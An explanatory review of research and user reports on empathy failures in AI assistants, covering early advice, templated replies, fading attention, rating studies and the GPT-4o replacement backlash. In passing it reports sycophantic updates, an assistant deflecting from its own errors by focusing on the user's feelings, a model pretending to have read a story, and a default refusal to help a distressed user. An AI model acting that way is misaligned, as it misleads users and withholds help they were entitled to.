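# User complaints about empathy in AI assistants: early advice, templated replies and fading warmth

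## The complaints and the terms needed to discuss them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of human writing, which produces the replies. People use assistants to draft emails and summarise articles, and increasingly to talk about grief, anxiety or trouble at home. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (Association for Psychological Science, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents had turned to AI for emotional support or mental health advice. Disappointed users often complain that the assistant offers solutions before acknowledging how they feel, repeats stock phrases, sounds generic or stiff, and attends less to their feelings as the conversation goes on.

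A constructed exchange shows all of these. A woman writes that her manager read her draft aloud to the whole team that morning and laughed at it, and that she wanted to disappear. The assistant answers, "Document the incident, then request a private meeting with your manager." She writes that she keeps seeing everyone's faces. "It's completely understandable to feel that way," the assistant replies. "Individuals in such situations may benefit from regular exercise." She says she feels stupid for caring so much. The assistant replies, "It's completely understandable to feel that way. Individuals experiencing workplace stress may benefit from speaking with a trusted colleague." When she says she cried in the car before she could drive home, the assistant sends an agenda for the meeting with her manager.

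### Checking each complaint in a transcript

A turn is one message in a conversation. Here it usually means one reply by the assistant, so the exchange above has four turns. Within a turn, researchers look at tactics, or what each sentence does for the listener. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) distinguish ten tactics in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*: emotional expression, empowerment, validation, information, paraphrasing, reappraisal (helping someone see the situation differently), self-disclosure, advice, offers of assistance, and questioning.

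A solution-first reply gives advice before acknowledging the feelings the user has expressed, or without acknowledging them at all, as in the opening turn of the exchange. A coder can identify one by checking whether the first sentence that advises comes before the first that acknowledges. "I'm sorry to hear that" is hard to classify. Gueorguieva and colleagues class it as emotional expression, a report of the speaker's own reaction, and it fits a lost parcel as well as a public humiliation. A coder who accepts it as acknowledgement will find fewer solution-first replies than one who requires the reply to name the feeling.

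A templated reply follows the same wording or the same sequence of moves whatever the user has said. Repeated wording, as in the middle two replies to the woman, is easy to spot, but repeated moves are harder to notice because an assistant can validate and then advise in different words each time. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measures repeated moves with tactic stickiness, the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the assistant's next turn.

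In this exchange, the opening reply contains only advice, the next two contain validation and advice, and the last contains only advice. A tactic therefore has five chances to carry over into the following turn (one after the opening reply and two after each of the middle ones). It does so four times, which gives a stickiness of 0.8. Some carrying over is harmless, since a good listener may well ask questions in two consecutive turns, so the figure means little without a human figure to compare it with.

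"Generic" and "formal" often turn up in the same complaint, but they need separate checks. A reply is generic if someone could send it unchanged to a person with a different problem. The advice about exercise is generic because nothing in it depends on the manager, the draft or the laughter. A reply is formal if it uses phrases like "individuals experiencing workplace stress" where a friend would say "you". A reply can be chatty and still generic, or formal and specific to what the user wrote.

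Fading attention is a change over the course of a conversation, so no single turn can establish it. Measuring it requires tracking how often the assistant acknowledges feeling at each point in the conversation, counting only the turns in which the user is still expressing some. Otherwise, a conversation that has moved on to the practicalities of a meeting would look like neglect. The agenda in the exchange does count, because the woman had just written about crying. Developers usually give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that come before the conversation and may include one to be warm. One possible cause of fading attention is instruction drift, the weakening of such an instruction's effect as the conversation lengthens. Attention to feeling could also fade without any such instruction, so the complaint and the proposed mechanism need separate evidence.

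### Validation, agreement and perceived empathy

Validation means telling a person that their feelings are understandable. Suppose the woman adds that she is going to resign tonight by writing to the whole company. "After being laughed at like that, of course you want to get out" validates her feeling, while "Yes, send it" endorses her plan. An assistant can validate the feeling and still question the plan, and many designs for a warmer assistant depend on this. An assistant can also fail by being sycophantic, which means agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts or the situation warrant.

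Research measures do not always separate validation from agreement. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, included agreeing with the person in their measure of validation, so a high score could reflect either. Gueorguieva and colleagues' codebook lists "You're not overreacting" as a sample phrase for validation, although it comes close to judging events the speaker has heard about from only one side. The psychologist Desmond Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that validating language could do real harm in the wrong context, and the association's article gives the example of a user who is considering suicide.

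Perceived empathy is how far a person judges a reply to show understanding and care, whether or not the system feels anything. Psychologists use "empathy" for several things, including sharing another's emotion, taking their perspective and wanting to relieve their distress. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," Mark Davis of Eckerd College told the association. Some scholars conclude that a machine without emotions cannot empathise at all. Studies of perceived empathy can avoid these disputes by examining behaviour that users can see, as *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) does. The complaints can be discussed in the same way, because the woman's grievance is about what the assistant wrote.

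### Who does the rating

A recipient rating is a judgement of a reply by the person it was written for, while a third-party rating comes from someone who was not in the conversation. Researchers can collect both on the same messages. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes a dataset that began with 501 people making voice recordings about a difficult personal situation. Other participants replied to 233 of them in writing, and Microsoft's Bing Chat replied to the rest. The speakers then rated how heard the reply made them feel. Later, 1,449 outside annotators judged the exchanges, estimating among other things how understood and cared for the speaker would feel.

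The recipient's and the outsider's judgments can differ because the outsider has only the text. The woman in the exchange knows how long she worked on the draft, whether this manager has done it before, and what she was hoping to hear. She also has to live with the results of the advice. Recipients are not necessarily harsher, since someone in distress may forgive a clumsy sentence that a detached reader would mark down.

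Even among outsiders, the result depends on who judges. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which rheumatologists and lupus patients rated GPT-4's and specialists' answers to questions about lupus on a scale from 0 to 10. For the Chinese-language answers, the rheumatologists rated GPT-4 clearly higher, while the patients' ratings showed no reliable difference. For the English answers, the patients rated GPT-4 higher by 1.32 points, while the rheumatologists' ratings showed no reliable difference. *EMPA* (2026) tries a compromise in a small pilot by having annotators study a card describing a character's worries and state of mind, then rate each turn in the first person as that character. This brings them closer to the recipient's position, though they still have nothing at stake.

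### Why readers prefer the messages that users complain about

The complaints seem at odds with many experiments in which AI-written messages do very well. Gueorguieva and colleagues call the evidence "overwhelming" and cite two reviews. In one, all 19 effect sizes favoured AI over human writers, with a pooled Hedges' g of 0.54. In the other, 13 of 15 studies favoured AI.

Hedges' g is roughly the average rating for AI minus the average rating for humans, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.54 means that a randomly chosen AI-written message gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human-written one about 65 times in 100, with the human-written message ahead in about a third of pairings.

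The 19 effect sizes come from *AI-Generated Empathy*, a narrative review by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026). Its companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, pools recent papers and preprints. Ong is also an author of the paper by Gueorguieva and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent.

The count of 13 in 15 comes from Howcroft and colleagues, who compared chatbots with doctors, nurses and other health workers. Both exceptions came from dermatology. The pooled difference was 0.87 in the chatbots' favor, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. It was based on the 13 studies with usable numbers, a slightly different 13 that includes one of the dermatology studies. Results from single studies ranged from −0.99, which clearly favored the humans, to 2.08. GPT-4 had a pooled lead of 1.03, while GPT-3.5's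 lead of 0.51 was not statistically significant. All the studies date from 2023 and 2024, and 14 of the 15 used unvalidated measures of empathy, often a single question.

Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) report a figure of 1.02 from four studies in a newer medical review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. Its search ended in March 2025, and its evidence overlaps with the earlier review's, so it adds little about newer models.

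The opposite effect appears when people believe they know who wrote the message. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants in which an AI wrote every reply and only the stated author varied. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. According to a summary by Harvard D3, a research institute, the label affected ratings of replies that expressed feeling or care, but made almost no difference to those that focused on understanding the person's situation.

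The penalty also appears in medicine. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), readers rated advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathic when it was labelled as coming from AI rather than a human. The penalty was almost as large when the label credited a human working with AI. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that empathy from a person is a sign of future closeness and commitment, and that an automated reply, which takes little effort, is a much weaker sign. The penalty may not be universal, since *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports no such bias against advice that people believed was AI-generated.

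These two effects are compatible, because one concerns the words and the other concerns their stated source. Ovsyannikova and colleagues measured both by comparing GPT-4 with volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Readers rated GPT-4's replies 0.83 points higher on a five-point compassion scale when they did not know the source, and 0.38 points higher when they did. Recipients may hold an AI label against a message more than these readers did. In *AI can help people feel heard*, a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, AI-generated messages made recipients feel more heard than human ones did. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' summary, that difference disappeared when both kinds of message were accurately labelled.

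Neither effect settles whether the complaints are justified, mainly because of how the experiments are designed. In the most common design, according to the APS Observer's *Teaching* column, researchers collect human and AI replies to a written scenario and have separate people rate them. In Howcroft and colleagues' review, every rater was an observer, and most of the studies looked at one-off interactions. A single message can't show whether replies become repetitive or less attentive over a conversation. "It's completely understandable to feel that way" is a decent sentence the first time but can seem templated when repeated. Zhan and colleagues likewise note that supporters in general have to adapt as new concerns surface.

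AI empathy probably gets high ratings less because the raters are outsiders than because they judge a single message. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies. In the last, participants described events from their own lives and received a reply from the source they had chosen, either a human or GPT-4o. Across the studies, people preferred to hear from a human but rated the AI replies they did receive more highly. So recipients can like a single AI message too.

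The instructions matter as well. Wenger and colleagues told GPT-4o to express warmth and care, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked GPT-4 for an empathetic response. People typing about a bad day don't normally ask for empathy, and the habit of offering solutions first may appear only when they don't. But the lack of instructions can't fully explain the complaints, because the chatbots in the medical studies mostly won without being told to be empathic.

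The AI's lead also depends on who wrote the human replies. When Wenger and colleagues used replies from five undergraduate research assistants, each answering twenty scenarios in a row, the AI scored 0.83 points higher on empathy on a seven-point scale. With replies from crisis responders and from writers picked for their skill, the lead fell to 0.18. A user who complains is probably comparing the assistant with a friend who knows her, or with the reply she was hoping for, and no experiment of this kind includes either.

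## What users say in reviews, forums and interviews

Most complaints about the manner of AI assistants are older than ChatGPT. By 2022, chat-based mental health apps had millions of downloads. Most of them followed scripts, choosing prewritten messages from a decision tree or by spotting keywords in what the user typed. Comparing complaints about those apps with complaints about language models gives a rough idea of which faults came from the scripts.

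### Scripted apps

Abd-Alrazaq, Alajlani and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions and Opinions of Patients About Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 37 studies, 32 of them on rule-based chatbots. Seven studies reported repetitive replies, and participants in one said that the repetition made the chatbot seem less real. In several studies, most participants found the chatbots friendly or emotionally responsive, but in others opinions were mixed. Twenty-four of the 37 studies had 50 participants or fewer. The review counts studies rather than people, so it doesn't show how many participants found the replies repetitive.

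Ahmed, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Thematic Analysis on User Reviews for Depression and Anxiety Chatbot Apps*, collected 205,581 app-store reviews of 11 apps, counted three stars or fewer as negative, and used software to sort the text into topics. More than 90% of the reviews they analysed were positive. In the 12,247 negative ones, users objected to hearing the same questions every day, to chatbots that forgot earlier conversations, and to chatbots that became too friendly. The researchers had picked only apps rated above four stars, which made a high share of praise likely. However, they had also excluded 66,423 reviews containing only simple praise. Including those would have raised the positive share to about 94%.

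Haque and Rubya (2023), in *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps*, analysed 6,245 longer reviews of ten apps, posted between 2019 and 2022, and lightly reworded the reviews they printed. Six of the ten apps let users answer only by choosing from preset replies, which explains much of what reviewers disliked. Reviewers described scripted messages triggered by a keyword, and loops they could leave only by agreeing with the chatbot. One wrote that the app "assumes the problem is always a mental distortion" and has little room for terrible things that really do happen to people. All ten apps drew on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question distorted thoughts, so the app was using the technique on this reviewer before anyone had established that it applied. Another reviewer found the tone so babyish that it felt like "texting with a preteen girl". But some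 people liked the preset conversations, including one who thought they were partly a strength because the app was there to supply tools and not to chat.

Researchers were still studying scripted chatbots after people had newer ones on their phones. *Current Landscape and Future Directions for Mental Health Conversational Agents for Youth* (Park, Singh and Wisniewski, 2025) covered 39 studies published up to February 2024, and none of the chatbots in them used a large language model. Thirteen studies reported limited or repetitive content, which is a third of the total but more than half of the 24 that reported any weakness. Six studies reported that young people liked the empathetic or friendly replies, and seven recorded complaints about machine-like traits. Park and colleagues suggested using more advanced language models to address the limited content.

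### What outlived the scripts

A language model writes each reply afresh, so the newer studies contain no complaints about chatbots running out of prepared messages or making users choose between three preset answers that are all wrong. Users still complain about repetition, shallow sympathy and early advice.

In the summer of 2023, when apps were in transition, eight mental health workers played clients like their own in conversations with Wysa, a mental health chatbot, and Replika, an AI companion, for *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Moylan and Doherty, 2025). A social worker posing as a victim of domestic violence told Wysa about the abuse, and it suggested a grounding exercise, which calms people by focusing their attention on their breath or surroundings. This solution-first reply is worrying because it treats her agitation as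 the problem and ignores her abuser. A trainee psychotherapist said twice that she was struggling and got the same lines back. Some therapists mirror a client's words on purpose, but these participants took the parroting as a lack of understanding.

Replika proposed exchanging selfies with the same social worker after she had described abuse, and an assistant psychologist called it "both impersonal and way too personal at the same time". Replika already ran on early GPT models, and half of the reviews that Ahmed and colleagues collected were about it, so scripts can't explain all the complaints about over-friendliness in those reviews.

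The eight testers were acting, and they had less than two years' professional experience on average. They also judged the apps by the standards of their training. The assistant psychologist who found Wysa "too instructional" said that in therapy it is better to "feel it out" than to give direct advice, but a user panicking on a bus might be glad of the breathing exercise.

*A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot* (Humphries, Msimango and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot tested between August and October 2024 at a clinic in Pietermaritzburg, South Africa, with 44 people who used the clinic's HIV services. All were transgender women or men who have sex with men, and all had mild or moderate symptoms of depression. For every message, five software agents running on GPT-4-turbo drafted responses from different viewpoints, such as rapport building or cognitive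 behavioural therapy, and a coordinating agent merged the drafts. Ten participants gave interviews after 20 to 30 minutes with the chatbot. The other 34 tried both the chatbot and a human counsellor, in random order, and then joined focus groups.

All of them considered the chatbot a valuable addition to the clinic's services, but one said that it "kept on asking the same questions over and over again" after she had answered them, and another said that it sent the same messages and did not respond to her concern. The chatbot repeated itself even though it used six agents and one of the stronger models of the day. The counselling programme behind it, which starts by identifying and exploring the problem, may be part of the cause, though the researchers did not test this. One man asked the chatbot to stop asking so many questions and suggest something that might help, which is the opposite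 of the complaint that advice comes too early.

Reactions to its warmth were just as mixed, sometimes within one interview. The participant who said using the chatbot was "like talking to a friend" also called it robotic and wanted more empathy. Another participant found it empathetic because it replied, "wow, you must be dealing with a lot right now". The reply was generic, but it still helped her feel a rapport.

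Satisfaction is higher still among people who choose an assistant for themselves. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, surveyed 270 people in 29 countries who were using ChatGPT for emotional support in April 2024, collecting both ratings and written answers. It was rated very helpful by 99 people, helpful by 97, a little helpful by 69 and not helpful at all by one. The reasons people gave for finding it unhelpful included superficial emotional engagement, limited information and a lack of professionalism. The near-unanimous approval is partly due to recruitment, since the survey excluded anyone who had used ChatGPT for this purpose only once or twice, and so would have missed people who gave up after getting a stiff list of tips.

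Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 users of generative chatbots for *It happened to be the perfect thing* and heard mostly praise, much of it for the quality of the guidance, especially about relationships. Participants also wanted the chatbots to have a more human-like memory. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, reports that patients managing chronic illnesses still had concerns about limited personalisation and human connection.

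If users value the guidance, their complaint about solutions must be narrower than an objection to all advice. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American chatbot users recruited between June and August 2025, all of whom used ChatGPT. Participants named both holding back from direct solutions and giving practical advice as parts of empathy. One man felt cared for because the chatbot gave him clear directions for easing his anxiety. Another said he already knew "the end solutions" and wanted the chatbot to ask what had happened and why he felt as he did, and then to offer suggestions slowly. A third pointed out that people who are venting may want no advice at all. Giving advice later would satisfy the second man, but the third participant wants the chatbot to recognise whether the user wants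 advice in the first place.

Users in these sources rarely complain that a chatbot's attention fades within a single conversation. The closest complaint is about memory, but it mostly concerns what a chatbot forgets between conversations. Cao and colleagues do cite an earlier study of simulated conversations between psychiatrists and patients, in which ChatGPT sometimes forgot its initial instructions and often repeated empathic phrases. Users may not notice a gradual decline, or may describe it as something else, such as repetition. Several of the studies also used sessions too short for attention to fade much.

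### Users who want less sympathy

Some users have the opposite complaint. A few of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed (the paper uses "a few" for fewer than a quarter) found empathy manipulative when it followed a failed task. One described a chatbot that glossed over its errors. When he got irritated, he said, "it focuses on my emotional reaction" instead of the problem he was raising. Another felt that the chatbot was trying to manipulate her a little, and said this would make her less open with it.

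A man who has asked three times for a corrected spreadsheet might receive a fourth faulty version with the message "I understand how frustrating this must be." The message might comfort him if a colleague had made the mistake. But the assistant caused the frustration and can end it by getting the sums right, so the message looks like a way of avoiding the work, even though it describes his feelings accurately.

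Most of the 21 also wanted little or no empathy when they were looking up facts, solving problems or doing their jobs. One man valued a gentle tone when he asked how to handle grief for his father, but found it misplaced when he later typed a quick question into the same chat and the sympathy carried over. Another participant thought empathy could get in the way of self-improvement, because a person trying to change doesn't want to hear that he is fine as he is. A woman said she sometimes wanted validation and no logic, but would prefer the chatbot to stay neutral about her husband, distinguishing between validating a feeling and taking a side.

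A user on OpenAI's forum describes complaining to ChatGPT about a product, apparently a bag, in a thread titled *ChatGPT Needs to Stop Simulating Empathy by Overwriting the User's Voice*. ChatGPT replied that it wasn't the user's fault, and that being tired or rushed would make the choice reasonable. The user was neither tired nor rushed, and wanted to talk about the product, but the reassurance ended the conversation by judging whether the feeling was reasonable. In the user's own language, which the thread doesn't name, the stock reassurance came out in broken sentences, and phrases beginning "Let's" sounded like a boss giving orders. ChatGPT kept replying this way after the user asked it to stop.

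Validation can therefore fail by attributing a feeling the user doesn't have, or by putting the assistant in the position of approving feelings that needed no approval. Counting validating sentences would miss both failures. A programmer in the thread, who used ChatGPT for debugging, complained that it had begun to talk like "a counselor or a boyfriend". But the thread also includes a plea to keep the sympathetic tone for someone who relied on it for emotional support. Making every reply warmer would please that person but irritate the programmer further. The thread is undated and has only a handful of contributors, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

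### The replacement of GPT-4o

That conflict became public on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o without a notice period. Old GPT-4o conversations would automatically open in GPT-5, according to release notes that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced the next day.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression, and that its warmth and understanding had felt human. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something like one, and 13% described relying on it for work, with 6% doing both. Attachment to GPT-4o is weak evidence of what GPT-5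 was doing wrong, but some posts were more specific. In one, a user accused GPT-5 of "consistently deflecting blame, ignoring user emotions, and even daring to make demands".

Many complaints were not about warmth. Users told OpenAI that GPT-5 was less creative, that the sudden change had damaged their businesses, and that paying customers should be able to choose their model. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts around model releases, one user recalls GPT-4o picking up irony and subtext in fiction, and complains that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it clearly hadn't. However, Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a small ethnography of X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, notes that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable.

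OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any final removal, Futurism reported. In a post reproduced in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and that the sudden withdrawal had been a mistake. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the withdrawal "a miss" in an interview with The Verge and was surprised by how strongly people felt about a model's personality (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*).

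OpenAI also said it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier based on feedback that it felt too formal ...", as Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. The headline equates warmth with sycophancy, which need not be the same, but users had already complained in April 2025 that GPT-4o was sucking up to them, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*. OpenAI withdrew the update responsible. Altman said the warmer GPT-5 should annoy most users less than GPT-4o had. He also worried about a small percentage of users who cannot tell reality from fiction or role-play, and Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* quotes him as not wanting AI to reinforce the delusions of people in a fragile state.

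Later model changes brought further complaints, only some of them about tone. The paraphrased posts about GPT-5.1 in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* concern nonsensical answers, lost context and a system that ignored the user's choice of model. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that in February it would end access to GPT-4o through its API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users campaigning under the hashtag #keep4o described GPT-4o's successors as "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". The paper's title disputes their claim that the newer models had less empathy, and the paper notes that no published study had yet measured this.

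These users were really distressed, but they could have been wrong that the new model was colder. On a single day in August 2025, they lost a familiar style, a set of working habits and the right to choose their model. They might well have called the new model cold even if its replies to a sad message contained as much acknowledgement as before. To find out, researchers would have to give both models the same messages and have people compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

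### Why complaints do not yield a failure rate

People who post reviews select themselves. Haque and Rubya point out that their data leave out users who are uncomfortable discussing their experiences online or don't care to. They also excluded reviews under 200 characters, which removed short comments such as "works fine". The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, and all of them used the protest slogan #keep4o, which satisfied GPT-5 users had no reason to use. Lai adds that people may heighten their grief or outrage in such posts because they are writing for an audience.

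Selection can also make assistants look better than they are. Luo and colleagues surveyed people who kept coming back, and Cao and colleagues accepted only people who had felt empathy from a chatbot at least once. The true level of dissatisfaction may not lie between the levels found in a protest hashtag and a survey of regulars, because neither sample was designed to represent users in general.

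These sources also don't report the number of conversations, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. If 100 people complain about stock phrases, and everyone affected complained, the failure rate is 10% in 1,000 conversations but 0.01% in a million. The rate is higher if most people who get a stock phrase don't complain. The 9% of negative reviews in Ahmed and colleagues' data can't be used as a failure rate, because it combines repetitive questions with payment problems and failed logins, and one review may describe a single bad evening or a year of daily use.

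*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a 2026 study at a German university clinic, drew its categories from the 100 of 245 patients who answered an open question. It states that the frequencies are not estimates for chatbot users at the clinic or anywhere else. Small samples also add noise. For one model in the Reddit study, the period before release contained only 24 posts, so a single post could shift a result by several percentage points.

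Estimating how often these problems occur requires judging all replies, including those that drew no complaints. Participants in SENSE-7 did this for their own conversations with an assistant.

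## What users marked as poor in their own conversations

To build SENSE-7, Suh and colleagues emailed a random sample of employees at a large technology company, and 109 completed the study. Over about four weeks, each held at least five conversations with an AI assistant whenever they felt they needed help. The 695 conversations averaged ten turns each. Participants brought their own problems, so a poor reply mattered to them. Unlike ordinary users, though, they received $50 for the first five conversations and $10 for each further one, up to a total of $100. The researchers also sent them daily reminders and asked for a variety of topics.

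The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four assistants to use throughout, without saying which. One was GPT-4, and another was GPT-4 with a system prompt about empathy. A third ran on Meta's Llama 2. The fourth ran on GPT-3.5, with an extra step before each reply to note what the user wanted and which details to remember.

Before each conversation, participants chose a topic, read definitions of seven kinds of empathic behaviour and stated how much empathy they wanted. Afterwards they rated each of the assistant's replies from very poor to very good, overall and on the seven dimensions, or marked it as not applicable. Then they rated the whole conversation on the same dimensions. A ten-turn conversation required 80 ratings of individual replies. A reply's seven ratings usually agreed closely, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1) of 0.96,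 and fatigue may be one reason.

### The seven dimensions

The examples below come from participants' conversations and their optional comments.

| Dimension | What the user looks for | A reply the user liked | A reply the user disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Recognition of their feelings | Told someone struggling to support a family that they seemed to face a lot of pressure | Answered worries about several projects with seven productivity tips |
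| Cognitive understanding | A grasp of their viewpoint and goals | Warned that its examples were simplified and left out some possible errors | Gave broad tips to someone who wanted a detailed plan for a backpacking trip |
| Response appropriateness | A fitting reply, including when to advise | Said it understood the user's anxiety, then gave advice | Went straight to solutions for trouble with a boss |
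| Prosocial expression | Concern and a wish to help | Closed by praising the user's efforts and urging them on | Told someone who was suing their own sister that it couldn't help |
| Interest | Curiosity about their experience | Asked to see a list of priorities before summarising it | Offered five solutions to a conflict with a friend without asking more |
| Contextual understanding | Attention to their circumstances | Offered several explanations for the behaviour of a friend who had just gone through a breakup | Answered sadness and possible depression with generic suggestions |
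| Relational continuity | Memory for what they have said | Recalled that the user had cut a dog's walk short | Wrote a five-paragraph email, twice, for someone who wanted a short blurb |

SENSE-7 uses a broad notion of empathy, so a poor mark may have little to do with feelings. The backpacker and the person who wanted a blurb had no distress to acknowledge, and most people would call their complaints failures to follow instructions. Participants valued this practical side, ranking cognitive understanding as the most important dimension, followed by response appropriateness and affective understanding. One wrote that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful".

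### The cases behind the complaints

Participant P3 told the assistant how badly a boss was affecting them, and rated the reply very poor for "jumping to solutions right away". When P3 wrote back with more about their feelings, the assistant pushed the same solution again. This probably made the early advice seem worse, because nothing P3 added had changed the answer. P14 also got advice, but only after the assistant wrote, "I can definitely understand why you're feeling anxious about this situation." P14 found that order really helpful, and didn't object to the sentence even though it would fit almost any anxious person.

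P60 was worried about making progress on several projects, and the assistant gave seven suggestions. "That is a lot of suggestions, and kind of overwhelming," P60 replied. The assistant apologised and listed three more, which it called simple and actionable. P60 rated this reply poor, called its empathy superficial, and said the same response from a person would have felt invalidating.

A coder who checked only whether advice came first might miss the problem with the second reply, since the apology comes before the advice. The assistant shortened the list in response to the feedback, but it treated P60's sense of being overwhelmed as a request for fewer items and never returned to the worry that had started the conversation. In the exit survey, P60 recalled first picturing empathy as phrases like "wow that sounds really hard". By the end, P60 wanted an assistant that could tell when to ask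 questions, when to validate and when to advise.

P39 described feeling sad and possibly depressed, and complained that the assistant was "giving me a generic response instead of tailoring a response to my needs". In another conversation, P39 was pleasantly surprised when the assistant asked to see a list of work priorities before summarising it. Each participant used the same assistant throughout, so P39's assistant asked for more information when summarising work priorities but not when responding to possible depression. One likely reason is that the assistant needed the list to summarise it, but could write general advice about sadness without knowing anything about the person.

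P76 wrote about guilt and heartbreak over suing their own sister. The assistant said it was really sorry to hear this but was "unable to provide the help that you need", and recommended talking to a mental health professional or a trusted person. Suh and colleagues describe this as the default response when participants raised sensitive topics or expressed strong negative emotions. P76 didn't object to the referral itself, but said "that's not how you lead". P76 was hurt because the assistant declined a plea for help, not because it gave advice too early. The reply mentioned the feeling first and contained hardly any advice.

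Some users gave poor marks for reasons that no outsider could have found in the transcript. P24 marked replies down for not including videos or inspiring talks, but had never asked for any. Another user opened with "simple steps to adopt", meaning leadership skills, and the assistant thought they wanted to adopt a child. A clarifying question would have helped.

Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) read all the comments for a follow-up paper, *From Measurement to Expertise*, and listed some of the most common complaints. These include early advice, repetition, generic or formal language, and overuse of the phrase "As an AI, I". The list also includes fading empathy, which users rarely mention in app reviews and interviews, but it doesn't show how many people noticed it. The ratings of individual replies could help to show how common fading is, but Suh and colleagues don't compare early turns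 with late ones.

### How often replies fell short

Participants judged empathy relevant to 45.9% of the 6,997 turns. In the other 54.1%, the user didn't need sympathy from the assistant.

All seven dimensions applied to 2,324 turns, and 12.7% of these, or about 295, received at least one mark of poor or very poor. Only 2.4% were poor on every dimension. In 195 turns, about two thirds of those with a poor mark, participants also marked another dimension as good. A single overall score would not show this mix, and a designer would need to know which part of a reply had failed in order to fix it.

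The 12.7% figure leaves out turns to which only some dimensions applied and includes faults such as forgetting a detail, so it is not a failure rate for assistants in general, or even for these four. The 295 turns are about 4% of all turns, but turns outside the group of 2,324 may also have received poor marks.

Suh and colleagues averaged the ratings of individual replies in each of the 672 conversations they could fully anonymise. By this measure, 604 conversations were good or very good and only 20 were poor or very poor. The complaints therefore come from people who were mostly satisfied. Some of the least satisfied may have dropped out, since 42 of the 151 people who submitted at least one conversation did not finish the study.

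The ratings of whole conversations also suggest that generic replies and poor memory were more widespread weaknesses than badly timed advice. Response appropriateness, which covers when to give advice, averaged 4.13 out of 5, significantly higher than contextual understanding (3.85) and relational continuity (3.83). But 43.7% of the conversations were about information tasks such as writing or learning a skill, where going straight to the answer is usually right. The average could therefore be high even if advice often came too early in conversations about personal problems.

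Recipient ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to the wording. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes three versions of a chatbot that coached people to exercise more. Some participants rated the deliberately unempathetic version as the most empathetic, although a language model that scored 237 of the conversations gave that version lower empathy scores. The researchers suggest that non-experts may struggle to tell levels of empathy apart. Some participants may also have felt better understood by a coach that got to the point.

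### One poor turn and the whole conversation

Suh and colleagues labelled a conversation as having a poor turn if the participant marked any reply in it as poor or very poor. The averages they report imply that about a quarter of conversations had one. Participants rated these conversations 0.657 points lower for overall empathy on the five-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for the assistant, the topic, the user's mood and various personal characteristics.

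The paper also reports the difference using Cohen's d, a measure similar to Hedges' g, which came to 1.142. With a difference this large, a randomly chosen conversation without a poor turn would be rated higher than one with a poor turn about 79 times in 100. The researchers write that even a single poor turn substantially lowered the overall rating.

The data don't establish that. The label covers conversations with one poor reply and conversations with six, so the 0.657 doesn't measure the effect of a single poor reply. It is also a correlation, which could have arisen in several other ways.

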